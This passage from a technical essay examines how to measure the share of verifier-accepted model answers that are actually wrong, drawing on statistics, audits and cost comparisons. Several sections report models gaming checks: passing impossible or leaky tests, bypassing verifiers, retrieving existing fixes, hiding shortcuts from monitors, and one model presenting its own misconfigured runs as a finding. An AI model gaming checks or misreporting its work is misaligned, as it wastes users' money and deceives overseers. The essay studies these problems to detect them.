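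In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) construct tasks whose tests no correct answer can pass. They change the expected result of one test or add a test that contradicts another, and tell the model to follow the task description if the tests conflict with it. Any answer that passes is therefore wrong. To check that the altered SWE-bench tasks are impossible, they run the reference solution and an empty patch on each, and remove any task that either one passes.

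GPT-5, a 2025 model, passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed expected result and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. On shorter programming problems with one changed expected result, it passed only 2.9 percent. The models could read and edit the tests in these experiments. Hiding the tests reduced passes on the altered tasks to almost zero, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks.

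These pass rates cannot be used as q, because ordinary tasks usually have a correct solution that passes. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of ordinary tasks correctly and passes 54 percent of the rest by a shortcut. Its acceptance rate would be 90.8 percent, and about 12 percent of its accepted answers would be wrong. The assumed 54 percent is doubtful, though, since a model may behave differently when it fails at a possible task than when the tests contradict the description.

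Auditors can also test other audit methods on the known errors from the impossible tasks. Language models that read the records of these runs recognised 86 to 89 percent of the wrong passes on the shorter problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the SWE-bench tasks. If a model caught half of the wrong answers and never flagged a correct one, q would be twice the share it flagged.

Running both the reference solution and an empty one is a useful check on ordinary tasks too. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined 125 command-line tasks that no model had passed honestly. The reference solution failed in 14. Models could pass another four only by bypassing the verifier, so every accepted answer to those four was wrong. Checking that an empty solution fails rules out only the simplest of these faults.

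### What each method reveals about q

The most direct way to estimate q is for an expert to judge a random sample of accepted answers. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) did this for models asked to produce counterexamples to mathematical statements. One of its authors judged 101 accepted answers and confirmed 99, so q was about 2.0 percent. The paper calls this a false-accept rate, but it is an accepted-error share. A reviewer from outside the project would have made the estimate more convincing.

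The other methods give less direct evidence. The table also includes isomorphic perturbation testing and the static leakiness audit, both described earlier.

| Method | What it measures | What it implies for q |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of a random sample | accepted answers judged wrong | estimate |
| Stricter tests, written in advance or for each patch | accepted answers that fail a new test | lower bound if every rejection is correct, otherwise an estimate that may be too high or too low |
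| Comparison with the reference, before review | accepted answers that behave differently | upper bound on the errors that the chosen inputs can reveal |
| Comparison with the reference, after review | differing answers judged wrong | estimate, probably too low if reviewers set aside doubtful cases |
| Isomorphic perturbation testing | accepted answers that fail after renaming | lower bound |
| Static leakiness audit | accepted programs that fail a larger suite before training | estimate by the larger suite's standard, for the untrained model |
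| Search for wrong patches that pass | tasks that accept a wrong patch | no estimate |
| Impossible tasks | passes when no correct answer can pass | no estimate for ordinary tasks |
| Fuzzing and rewritten answers | verifier errors on constructed answers | no estimate unless the constructed answers match the model's own |

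## How can the gap be measured in a system in use?

A developer who runs a reasoning model usually keeps a record of every prompt, answer and verdict. Moya and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from this record alone whether any of the accepted answers are wrong. To measure the gap, the developer needs information about correctness that doesn't come from the verifier.

### Why the verifier's record is not enough

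The proof compares two possible worlds with the same model, prompts and verifier. In the first world every accepted answer is right, and in the second some are wrong. The verifier is a fixed program whose verdict depends only on the prompt and the answer, so it returns the same verdicts in both worlds. Training depends only on these verdicts, so the model changes in the same way. Any record is therefore equally likely in both worlds.

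Proposition 4.1 applies this to monitors, which are algorithms that read the record and are meant to raise an alarm when the verifier has accepted errors. A monitor that raises the alarm in 80 percent of runs with such errors will also raise it in 80 percent of runs without them. Better logging would not help, because the record in the proof already includes the model's parameters, output probabilities and gradients.

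Proposition 4.2 concerns a developer who knows that some accepted answers are wrong and wants to find them. For any accepted answer, there are two possible worlds that produce identical records and both contain errors, but the answer is correct in one and wrong in the other. Because the records are identical, a monitor is equally likely to label the answer correct in both worlds. Its chances of being wrong in the two worlds therefore add up to 100 percent, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

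These results are less discouraging than they sound, because they allow for every possible division of the accepted answers into right and wrong, including absurd ones. Anyone who can read Python can rule out many of these divisions by reading the programs. Reading the programs and running a stricter test suite both add information from outside the verifier. The propositions do show that errors can't be found from the reward curve alone. A sudden jump in acceptance is a good reason to look at some answers, but it could also happen because the model has just learned to do the task.

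### Drawing a sample

In Moya and colleagues' terms, an audit shows whether one accepted answer is right, which rules out every world inconsistent with that result. The developer should write down the reference standard before anyone grades an answer. In Rajan's audit of software fixes, the share of errors ranged from about 6 to 61 percent depending on the standard, a much wider range than chance would produce in a sample of reasonable size.

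The standard should also cover small mistakes. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic error finder on 11 preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in all of them. But a paper with a mistake can still have a correct main result. Nie and colleagues point out that an error nobody would mind in a proof sketch could cause a severe accident in a production system.

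The developer also needs to know the cost of every attempt, including rejected attempts, retries and runs that hit a time limit. Suppose a system makes 10,000 attempts at $1 each and the verifier accepts 6,000 of the answers. Each accepted answer then costs $1.67 on average.

The next step is to draw a random sample of the accepted answers. User complaints and odd-looking answers help to find faults, but they can't be used to estimate q because they aren't representative of all accepted answers. The graders shouldn't see the verifier's verdict, since they may check an answer less carefully if they know it passed. The developer should also mix in some rejected answers so that the graders can't assume every answer passed. Grading the rejected answers also helps the developer estimate how many correct answers the verifier rejects.

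Suppose experts grade 300 accepted answers and find that 45 are wrong, so q is 15 percent. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, is

[q̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√(q̂(1 − q̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here q̂ is the share of wrong answers in the sample, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The interval runs from 11.4 to 19.5 percent. The cost ratio, 1/(1 − q), is therefore 1.18 (range 1.13 to 1.24), and a genuine success costs $1.96 (range $1.88 to $2.07).

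The experts also grade 200 of the 4,000 rejected answers and find that 20 are right. This suggests that the verifier rejected about 400 right answers. It accepted about 5,100 right answers, so it rejects roughly 7 percent of right answers. The cost ratio doesn't include the rejected ones, but a developer who could recover them all would pay $1.82 per right answer.

Graders will disagree about some answers. If they can't agree on 15 of the 45, the developer can report both possible values of q, 10 percent if those 15 are right and 15 percent if they are wrong. The corresponding cost ratios are 1.11 and 1.18. The same approach works for suspected cheating that nobody can confirm.

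### How many answers to audit

The table keeps the share of wrong answers at 15 percent and changes only the size of the sample.

| Accepted answers audited | Found wrong | 95% interval for q | Range of the cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 7.1–29.1% | 1.08–1.41 |
| 100 | 15 | 9.3–23.3% | 1.10–1.30 |
| 300 | 45 | 11.4–19.5% | 1.13–1.24 |
| 1,200 | 180 | 13.1–17.1% | 1.15–1.21 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many graded answers. The total number of answers the system produces hardly affects the width, so 300 answers drawn from six million are about as informative as 300 drawn from 6,000.

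An audit may find no errors even when some accepted answers are wrong. If 3 percent of accepted answers were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain no wrong answers about 5 percent of the time. The estimate of the cost ratio becomes less precise as q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, grows. If experts found 180 wrong answers among 300, the ratio would be 2.5, with a range of 2.2 to 2.9.

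Detecting a change in q takes more graded answers than estimating q once. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in q from 15 to 20 percent, a developer needs to grade about 900 answers in each of two audits. With 300 answers in each, the developer would probably miss the rise.

All these figures assume that the graded answers are independent, which several answers to the same task are not. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier's failures on eight answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of this. If an auditor grades n answers, with m from each task and a correlation of ρ between them, the sample is worth about

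n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With eight answers per task and a correlation of 0.53, a sample of 300 is worth only about 64. Spreading the audit over more tasks avoids most of this loss.

### Hard tasks

A single figure for q can hide a large difference between easy and hard tasks. Suppose 80 percent of a system's accepted answers are for easy tasks, and 5 percent of those are wrong. The other 20 percent are for hard tasks, and 55 percent of those are wrong. The overall q is 15 percent, but the cost ratio is 1.05 on easy tasks and 2.22 on hard ones.

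A simple random sample of 300 would include only about 60 answers to hard tasks. The auditor could instead grade 190 answers to easy tasks and 110 to hard ones, then weight each group by its share of all accepted answers:

q = 0.8 × q_easy + 0.2 × q_hard

The overall estimate is then about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 510, and the sample also gives a usable separate estimate for the hard tasks. The weights are essential, because dividing the number of errors by 300 would give about 23 percent.

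The auditor can sort tasks by any measure available before grading, such as an earlier model's acceptance rate. A crude measure makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Rejected answers also need to be sampled and checked, from both easy and hard problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 49.0 percent of the correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent in the easiest. A sample of rejected answers from easy problems alone would have missed nearly all of these errors.

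### Why one audit is not enough

A developer might hope to avoid repeated audits by calculating the cost ratio from the verifier's known error rates. Nie and colleagues give a formula for the number of accepted answers an expert has to read to find one valid answer, and this number is the same as the cost ratio. If r is the share of attempts that are right,

a/g = 1 + (1 − r)·FPR / (r·(1 − FNR))

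where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. But these rates change with the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that accepted 32 percent of a weaker model's wrong answers and 83 percent of a stronger model's.

Suppose the false negative rate is 10 percent and a model is right 60 percent of the time. With a false positive rate of 32 percent, the cost ratio is 1.24. If the false positive rate rises to 83 percent with accuracy unchanged, the ratio becomes 1.61. If accuracy also rises to 90 percent, the ratio is only 1.10, even though the verifier has become much worse at catching mistakes. The developer can't tell from the old error rates which of these has happened, so each new model or verifier needs a new audit. A large change in the mix of tasks is also a good reason to repeat the audit.

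A system can also check a few answers continuously. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) describes a system in which a cheap verifier decides the clear cases and sends the doubtful ones to an oracle. It also sends the oracle a small random share of the clear cases. Without these random checks, a verifier with too lenient a threshold could go on accepting wrong answers unnoticed.

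Clear and doubtful answers then have different chances of being checked, so Hajihashemi and Shen divide each result by the probability that it was checked. A developer can use the same method to estimate q. Suppose a verifier accepts 10,000 answers, 9,000 of them with high confidence. Experts check 2 percent of the confident acceptances and find 9 errors among 180. They check all 1,000 of the others and find 300 errors. Each of the 9 errors counts as 50 because only 1 in 50 confident acceptances was checked. This gives 450 + 300 = 750 wrong answers, or an estimated q of 7.5 percent. The share of errors among the checked answers is 26 percent, which is much too high an estimate because the experts checked every doubtful answer but few of the confident ones.

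### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Graders also make mistakes, and the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects for them. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let s be the share of wrong answers that the grader flags, and u the share of right answers that the grader flags by mistake. The share of all accepted answers that the grader flags is

F = s·q + u·(1 − q)

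and solving for q gives

q = (F − u)/(s − u)

Suppose a developer uses a model judge to grade the 300 accepted answers that the experts have already graded. It flags 36 of the 45 wrong answers and 24 of the 255 right ones, so s is 80 percent and u is 9.4 percent. The judge is then run on another 10,000 accepted answers and flags 19 percent of them. The formula gives a q of 13.6 percent.

The result depends heavily on u because most accepted answers are right, so even a low u produces many mistaken flags. If u were 5 percent, q would be 18.7 percent, and if u were 15 percent, q would be 6.2 percent. The formula also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new answers as on the old ones, so rates measured on another model's answers may not apply.

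### Combining cheap judgements with expert ones

Prediction-powered inference uses the experts' grades to correct the judge's bias directly. In its simplest form, the estimate is the share that the judge flags in the large set, plus the difference between the experts' share and the judge's share in the small set:

q = 19% + (15% − 20%) = 14%

If the expert sample is random and comes from the same stream of answers, this estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. A bad judge only makes it less precise. In the example, the 95 percent margin of error is 3.8 points, compared with 4.0 for the experts' grades alone, so the 10,000 judgements improve the precision very little.

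A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. The best weight in this case is about 0.55:

q = 15% + 0.55 × (19% − 20%) = 14.5%

The margin of error falls to 3.2 points. Experts working alone would need about 490 grades to match that, so using the judge saves nearly 40 percent of the expert work.

Dorner and colleagues proved in 2024 that no method of this kind can save more than half of the expert grades if the judge is right about the answers no more often than the model is right about the tasks. Even with unlimited judgements, the fraction saved is at most ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If the model and the judge are both right 90 percent of the time, ρ² is at most 0.44, so the developer still needs at least 56 percent of the expert grades.

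The limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no judge better than the model it grades. It also applies to audits of accepted answers, where the judge's accuracy should be compared with the share of accepted answers that are right. If q is 5 percent, that share is 95 percent, and the saving can exceed half only if the judge is right more than 95 percent of the time. A judge that approved every answer would be right 95 percent of the time without saving anything.

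Adding more judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges carry about as much information as two independent votes. In a simple model where every pair of judges has the same correlation, this finding implies a correlation of about 0.44, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.3 independent votes. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. A developer who uses a panel should treat it as a single grader and compare its verdicts with the experts'.

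Asking one judge repeatedly has a similar limit. Nie and colleagues capped the rate at which a judge rejected valid mathematical solutions and counted how many invalid ones it caught. The count rose with repeated votes and then levelled off. The same model did better when it proposed specific errors and then checked each one. On one set of research problems, it ranked a bad solution below a good one 68 percent of the time, but it ranked a real, serious error above a harmless or imaginary one 90 percent of the time. Human graders might also work faster from a list of possible errors, but the list could distract them from errors that aren't on it.

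### Would a maintainer merge the code?

The published audit closest to this procedure is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging adds it to the main version. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers of three open-source projects to review patches by five models, the newest from late 2025. The models had attempted 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 265 of their 475 patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

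The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They couldn't run the projects' usual checks on such old code, so METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests, which may have made them more lenient. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which the models hadn't been told to write.

On average, the share of patches that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers would merge. Since about 56 percent passed, this implies that maintainers would merge about 21 percent of all patches. By that standard, it takes about 2.7 times as many attempts to get a genuine success as to get an accepted answer.

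That figure overstates the gap because maintainers also reject good work. METR had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68 percent. METR divides the models' merge rates by 0.68, which reduces the gap to 24.2 points and the cost ratio to about 1.8. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with u at 32 percent and s at 100 percent, so it assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they sometimes do, the true ratio is higher.

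The correction is uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches. The 95 percent interval for the 68 percent figure runs from about 54 to 80 percent, so the cost ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.1. METR's error margins do not include this uncertainty.

METR also checked for good patches that the tests had rejected. Maintainers reviewed 31 rejected patches on 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task. With so few tasks, the true share of such tasks could be as high as 18 percent.

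The maintainers' standard was also stricter than correctness. They rejected some patches because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but they rejected others that worked because they had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. A developer who only needs working code should count only the patches that didn't work, which would give a lower ratio. The models also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. Many of the rejected patches might have needed only a small correction, so the money spent on them may not all have been wasted.

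It is unclear whether the gap is growing. In the main analysis, the merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of growth.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) made an earlier comparison on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. METR picked one run per task at random, and its own staff judged whether the patch could be merged without substantial extra work. Agents often wrote code that worked but had too few tests, bad formatting or other quality problems. The reference patches averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study, and a larger change gives a model more chances to fall short in ways that tests don't check.

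### Work that has no tests

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, graded models' work by the standard it applies to its own employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. Their success rate was nevertheless zero, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it.

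In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check would have accepted this work if it tested only whether the experiment had run and the report contained findings.

Models that fail every task in a small trial may still succeed at some similar tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report 11 tasks in *The Epoch Brief*, and a model that succeeds 24 percent of the time would fail all 11 in about one trial in 20. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The remaining tasks therefore underrepresent the work that models can already do.

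*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a second round, all six models again fell short of the employee standard, including the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results. No automatic verifier accepted or rejected the work in either round, so the results can't be used to calculate q. But they show that a model can lead on benchmarks and still produce work that an employer would send back.

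### Merges, reverts and reopened tickets

Organisations that use coding agents can collect other evidence with almost no effort. They can check whether someone merged a change, whether someone later reverted it, and whether a user reopened the ticket it should have resolved. These signals come from real use, but they arrive slowly and are biased.

A merge is the quickest of the three and probably the least informative. METR's maintainers would have merged only 68 percent of patches that the same projects had already merged, so the decision depends a good deal on who reviews the change. A busy reviewer may also merge a change mainly because it passed the tests, in which case the merge adds almost no information to the verifier's result.

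Reverts reveal only the errors that someone has noticed. Let d be the probability that someone has found and reverted a wrong change by a certain age, and b the probability that someone has reverted a right change for another reason. The share of changes reverted by that age is

q·d + (1 − q)·b

Suppose q is 15 percent and b is 1 percent. If people revert a fifth of wrong changes within a month, the overall revert rate is 3.9 percent, and a developer might conclude that fewer than 4 percent of the changes were wrong. If people revert half of wrong changes within a year, the overall rate is 8.4 percent. A new model with a month of history would then look more than twice as reliable as an equally good model with a year of history. Comparing changes of the same age avoids this error.

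Comparing changes of the same age doesn't remove the bias if one model's errors are harder to notice. A program that fails at once is likely to be reverted quickly, but one that returns slightly wrong totals may stay in use for years. Reopened tickets have the same problem. In addition, some users give up or work around the fault without reopening the ticket, while others reopen it to ask for something new.

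Delayed signals are more useful when combined with a random audit. If experts find 45 wrong changes among 300, and people have reverted 9 of those 45 after a month, then d, the share of wrong changes reverted, is about 20 percent at that age. The developer can then use the revert rate instead of the model judge in prediction-powered inference, where the experts' grades correct its bias. The revert rate will add little precision to a single audit because so few of the errors are reverted. It is mainly useful between audits, when a change in the rate at a fixed age is a reason to run the next audit sooner.

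## When is a better verifier worth its price?

A stricter verifier costs more to run and usually rejects a few more correct answers. Whether it saves money depends largely on what happens when someone acts on a wrong answer that the verifier accepted. Neither c/a nor c/g includes that loss, so comparing verifiers takes two more terms. Let w be the cost of checking, averaged over all attempts, and L the average loss from acting on an accepted error. The cost per genuine success becomes

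(c + w + L·h)/g

The table compares two hypothetical verifiers that check the same model at $1 per attempt.

| | w | a | g | h | Cost per accepted answer | Cost per genuine success, L = 0 | Cost per genuine success, L = $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier | $0 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.32 | $1.25 | $2.08 | $3.42 |
| Strict verifier | $0.20 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 | $2.40 | $2.61 | $2.78 |

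The weak verifier is cheaper if accepted errors do no harm, but the strict one becomes cheaper once the cost of each accepted error, L, exceeds about $0.91. For each genuine success, the strict verifier lets through 0.58 fewer errors and adds $0.53 to the production cost, so preventing one error costs about $0.91. A developer who compared only the cost per accepted answer would think the strict verifier almost twice as expensive, whatever the value of L.

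Checking costs can be substantial, and *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes running tests as an important bottleneck in training coding agents. A developer can reduce w by running the strict check only on answers that the weak one accepts. If the final verdicts stay the same, this lowers w to $0.16 and the break-even loss to $0.76. But if the strict check cost $9 per accepted answer, about what the full TestJack audit cost per run, it would pay for itself only when an accepted error did more than about $27 of damage.

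With L = 0, the strict verifier would cost more per genuine success even if it were free to run ($2.17 compared with $2.08), because it rejects some correct answers and can't turn wrong answers into right ones. A stricter check recovers its price by preventing losses or by redirecting retries and training.

### Retries

Suppose all tasks are equally hard and a system retries each one until the verifier accepts an answer. With the weak verifier, it takes 1.25 attempts on average, and 60 percent of the accepted answers are right. With the strict verifier, it takes two attempts on average, and 92 percent are right. If successes are interchangeable, the developer can make up for the wrong answers by attempting more tasks. But if every task has to be done, L should include the value of a task that wrongly looks finished.

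*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures the benefit of retrying by "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If the model above is right on 48 percent of attempts, the gain is 12 percentage points with the weak verifier and 44 with the strict one.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 language models on nine sets of tasks. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model of another family check them. One likely reason is that recent reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of the Qwen3 models' solutions but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A developer should therefore prefer a verifier from a different family when prices are similar.

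Verifier gain can overstate what retries achieve when tasks differ in difficulty. In the earlier example with one easy and one hard task, it predicts a 49-point improvement, but unlimited retries add only 13 points because most of them go to the hard task. The predicted gains correlated well with the measured ones in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but a correlation can be high even if every prediction is too large.

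### Cascades and their blind spots

In a cascade, a cheap model answers every query, a verifier checks each answer, and only the rejected queries go to an expensive model. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) built cascades for mathematics problems, where they could compare each answer with a key the verifier never saw.

They call the verifier's false positive rate its blind spot. With GPT-4o mini as the verifier, this rate rose from 12 percent on answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 55 percent on answers from one with 14 billion, probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, so their users may still receive fewer wrong answers.

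A better verifier accepted fewer wrong answers but sent more queries to the expensive model. On hard competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model was wrong 39 percent of the time. As the verifier, GPT-4o mini accepted 42 percent of the wrong answers, or about 16 per 100 queries. GPT-4.1 accepted about 5 percent of them, or 2 per 100 queries, but it rejected 46 percent of all answers, including roughly 15 percent of the correct ones.

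With a verifier that has a small blind spot, the cascade still answers 54 percent of queries without the expensive model, so it saves money as long as the cheap model and the verifier together cost less than 54 percent of an expensive answer. It also prevents 14 accepted errors per 100 queries, which could be worth more than the extra calls. Rajput and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a fixed verifier can't offer both a small blind spot and a low cost.

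Their warning about monitoring is more convincing. They fine-tuned the cheap model on corrected answers to the queries the verifier had rejected, hoping it would need the expensive model less often, but the cheap model got worse. In one run, the verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3 percent while the true error rate of delivered answers rose from 14 to as high as 32 percent.

Even if such a loop worked, its training data would contain only mistakes that the verifier had caught. Rajput and colleagues derive that the remaining error can't fall below approximately the initial error rate times the blind spot. With an initial error rate of 20 percent and a blind spot of 40 percent, this floor is 8 percent. They could confirm it only in a simulation, because fine-tuning never improved a real model.

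Hajihashemi and Shen's random oracle checks would help expose such a decline. If an oracle check costs $5, checking 2 percent of the weak verifier's acceptances in the example at the start of this section adds eight cents to w. Their system also keeps several cheap verifiers and learns which to use from their prices and past agreement with the oracle. They report higher accuracy at lower cost than with any single cheap verifier. However, their guarantee limits the false positive rate, not the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

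### What have better verifiers bought in training?

A better verifier can raise g when a developer trains against it. The developer does the extra checking only during training, and every later attempt benefits.

The improvements that need the least extra compute recover correct answers that a matcher rejects. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks only the matcher's rejections. It raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6 percent longer, but its false positive rate is unknown. Huang and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model of the same size in the same role. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3 percent, up from 55.0 percent with the matcher alone, and training took 25.7 percent longer. Training for longer with the matcher alone did not reach the same accuracy.

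If those accuracies held in use, the second verifier would cut the number of attempts per correct answer by about 4 percent. The extra training would pay for itself once the developer had spent about 6.4 times the original training cost on attempts. That level of spending is easy to reach for a widely used model but not for a small research project.

A verifier that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers sometimes improves training very little. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, which classifies answers far more accurately than the matcher Math-Verify but improved training by only 0.8 points. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their second verifier, which raised its precision from 68 to 73 percent and its recall from 49 to 62 percent on answers that the matcher had rejected. The model trained with it reached only 55.6 percent, because the model learned to exploit the verifier. A fixed test set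 doesn't include the answers that a model will learn to write during training. Verifiers that gave a verdict without writing out reasoning were harder to fool.

Accuracy still matters at the extremes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it.

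Developers can also use a verifier to select training data. In *The Verification Horizon*, an AI agent scored 19,050 records of models writing whole programs. A model fine-tuned on roughly the higher-scoring half scored 23.5 on a benchmark, compared with 21.6 for a model fine-tuned on a random half, but training for longer on all the records gave 24.8. Selection therefore saved training time but required scoring every record. The advantage over a random half may be partly chance, since the score of the model trained on all the records was 23.1, 21.2 and 24.8 at successive checkpoints.

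The largest gain in that paper came from monitoring how a coding agent reached its answer. The monitor checked the agent's commands, file edits and network use, and penalised shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. The table gives averages over three software benchmarks and counts a pass as genuine if the monitor found no shortcut. The costs assume $1 per attempt and exclude monitoring.

| | Acceptance rate | Passes without a shortcut | Passes with a shortcut | c/a | c/g |
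|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the monitor | 68.8% | 40.2% | 28.6% | $1.45 | $2.49 |
| Trained with the monitor | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.6% | $1.64 | $1.65 |

The monitor reduced the cost per genuine success by a third, but a developer who tracked only acceptance would have concluded that it made the agent worse. These figures may overstate the monitor's benefit, because the researchers used it both to train the agent and to count the shortcuts. Any shortcut the agent had learned to hide from the monitor would have been left out of the count.

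Some repairs cost little because they remove the source of the error. Gupta and Joshi report an automated loop that fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. In Zhang's MBPP study, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the accepted errors. Judges are harder to repair. In one study, fine-tuning judges on known tricks prevented all eight collapses caused by false acceptances, but a new search found tricks that still worked on them 9 to 31 percent of the time.

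### Paying for audits or an oracle during training

Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based only on the verifier's record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct answers. As in their earlier proofs, they compare two possible worlds that produce the same record, but here the accepted errors in one world are the correct answers in the other. A penalty for drifting from the original model can't provide the guarantee either.

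Their own correction uses audits of accepted answers. Let h_A be the probability that the model gives one of the audited wrong answers. Pushing h_A down directly can also suppress correct answers, because the two share parameters. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the push that would change acceptance:

dθ/dt = ∇a − λP∇h_A

Here λ sets the strength of the correction, and P removes any component that points along ∇a. Acceptance then grows at the same rate, at that moment, as it would without the correction. Since a = g + h, whatever the correction takes from h it adds to g. If the audits cover every error the model makes, h falls whenever

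λ‖P∇h‖² > ∇h·∇a

The left side is the strength of the correction, and the right side is the rate at which ordinary training would increase h.

On the two-digit check described earlier, a model trained with ordinary GRPO was right only 2.2 percent of the time. With the correction, it was right 97.2 percent of the time when all accepted answers were audited and 95.2 percent when a random quarter were. At $1 per attempt, a genuine success costs about $45 without the correction, $1.03 with full auditing and $1.05 with a quarter audited. Auditing the other three quarters therefore saves only about two cents per later success.

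Partial auditing probably worked so well because nearly all the errors came from copying the hint, so auditing one copied answer helps suppress the others. Auditing would help less where each wrong answer has a different cause, as with the accepted Python programs in Zhang's study. The audits were also always right, while expert reviews are sometimes wrong.

A simpler approach is to replace the verifier with an oracle, meaning an exact verifier, at regular intervals. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* found that using the oracle on one step in ten was enough to rescue most runs that would otherwise have levelled off too early. Runs that would otherwise have collapsed needed it on every second step. If the ordinary verifier is free, w during training is a tenth of the oracle's price in the first case and half in the second.

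In most cases, the models trained with the oracle kept the behaviour that triggered false acceptances but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so the models could learn only from the oracle steps. A developer would gain nothing by using that verifier to filter the finished model's answers.

### Can a fixed verifier stay adequate?

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed verifier remains effective as models improve. People can't state everything they want in advance, so every check covers only part of what they want. A stronger model finds more ways to pass the check without doing the rest. The paper concludes that developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers.

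In its coding experiments, the researchers first removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it. After that, attempts that tampered with the tests succeeded less often than average, but attempts in which the agent retrieved an existing solution passed 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent overall. The researchers therefore updated the monitor throughout training as they found new shortcuts.

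*NOVA* gives a different reason for a better verifier, which applies even if the model never learns to exploit the verifier. A system finds the easy discoveries first, so new ones become rarer. Suppose 20 percent of its candidates are new and correct, 50 percent are wrong, and the rest repeat earlier discoveries. If the verifier accepts every correct candidate, new discoveries outnumber accepted errors as long as the false positive rate is below 40 percent. Once only 1 percent of candidates are new and correct, with the same share wrong, the false positive rate must be below 2 percent for that to hold. *NOVA* calls this the contamination trap.

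However, cheap verifiers have often been good enough. Models have learned despite substantial random noise in their rewards, and an inexpensive judge produced most of the available improvement on medical, legal and financial questions. Gupta and Joshi also describe a tool-based check that was right about only 25 to 39 percent of the answers it accepted. Training improved in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark when the check gave some answers more weight in a vote, but using it to discard answers made training worse.

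The evidence doesn't support the claim that every fixed verifier eventually fails. *The Verification Horizon* cites Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of what programs do for every possible program. The theorem holds whether a weak or a strong model writes the programs, so it doesn't show that a verifier gets worse as models improve. The paper's experiments show that some verifiers had flaws a model could learn to exploit, but with the leaky MBPP tests, accepted errors didn't increase over 800 steps. Most of the favourable results come from short training runs and don't show that the same verifier would suit a much stronger model.

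A developer can allow for this by including repeated audits in w. An expert review of 300 accepted answers at $5 each, spread over 100,000 attempts, adds 1.5 cents per attempt. In the example at the start of this section, with L at $2, choosing the wrong verifier costs 64 cents per genuine success.
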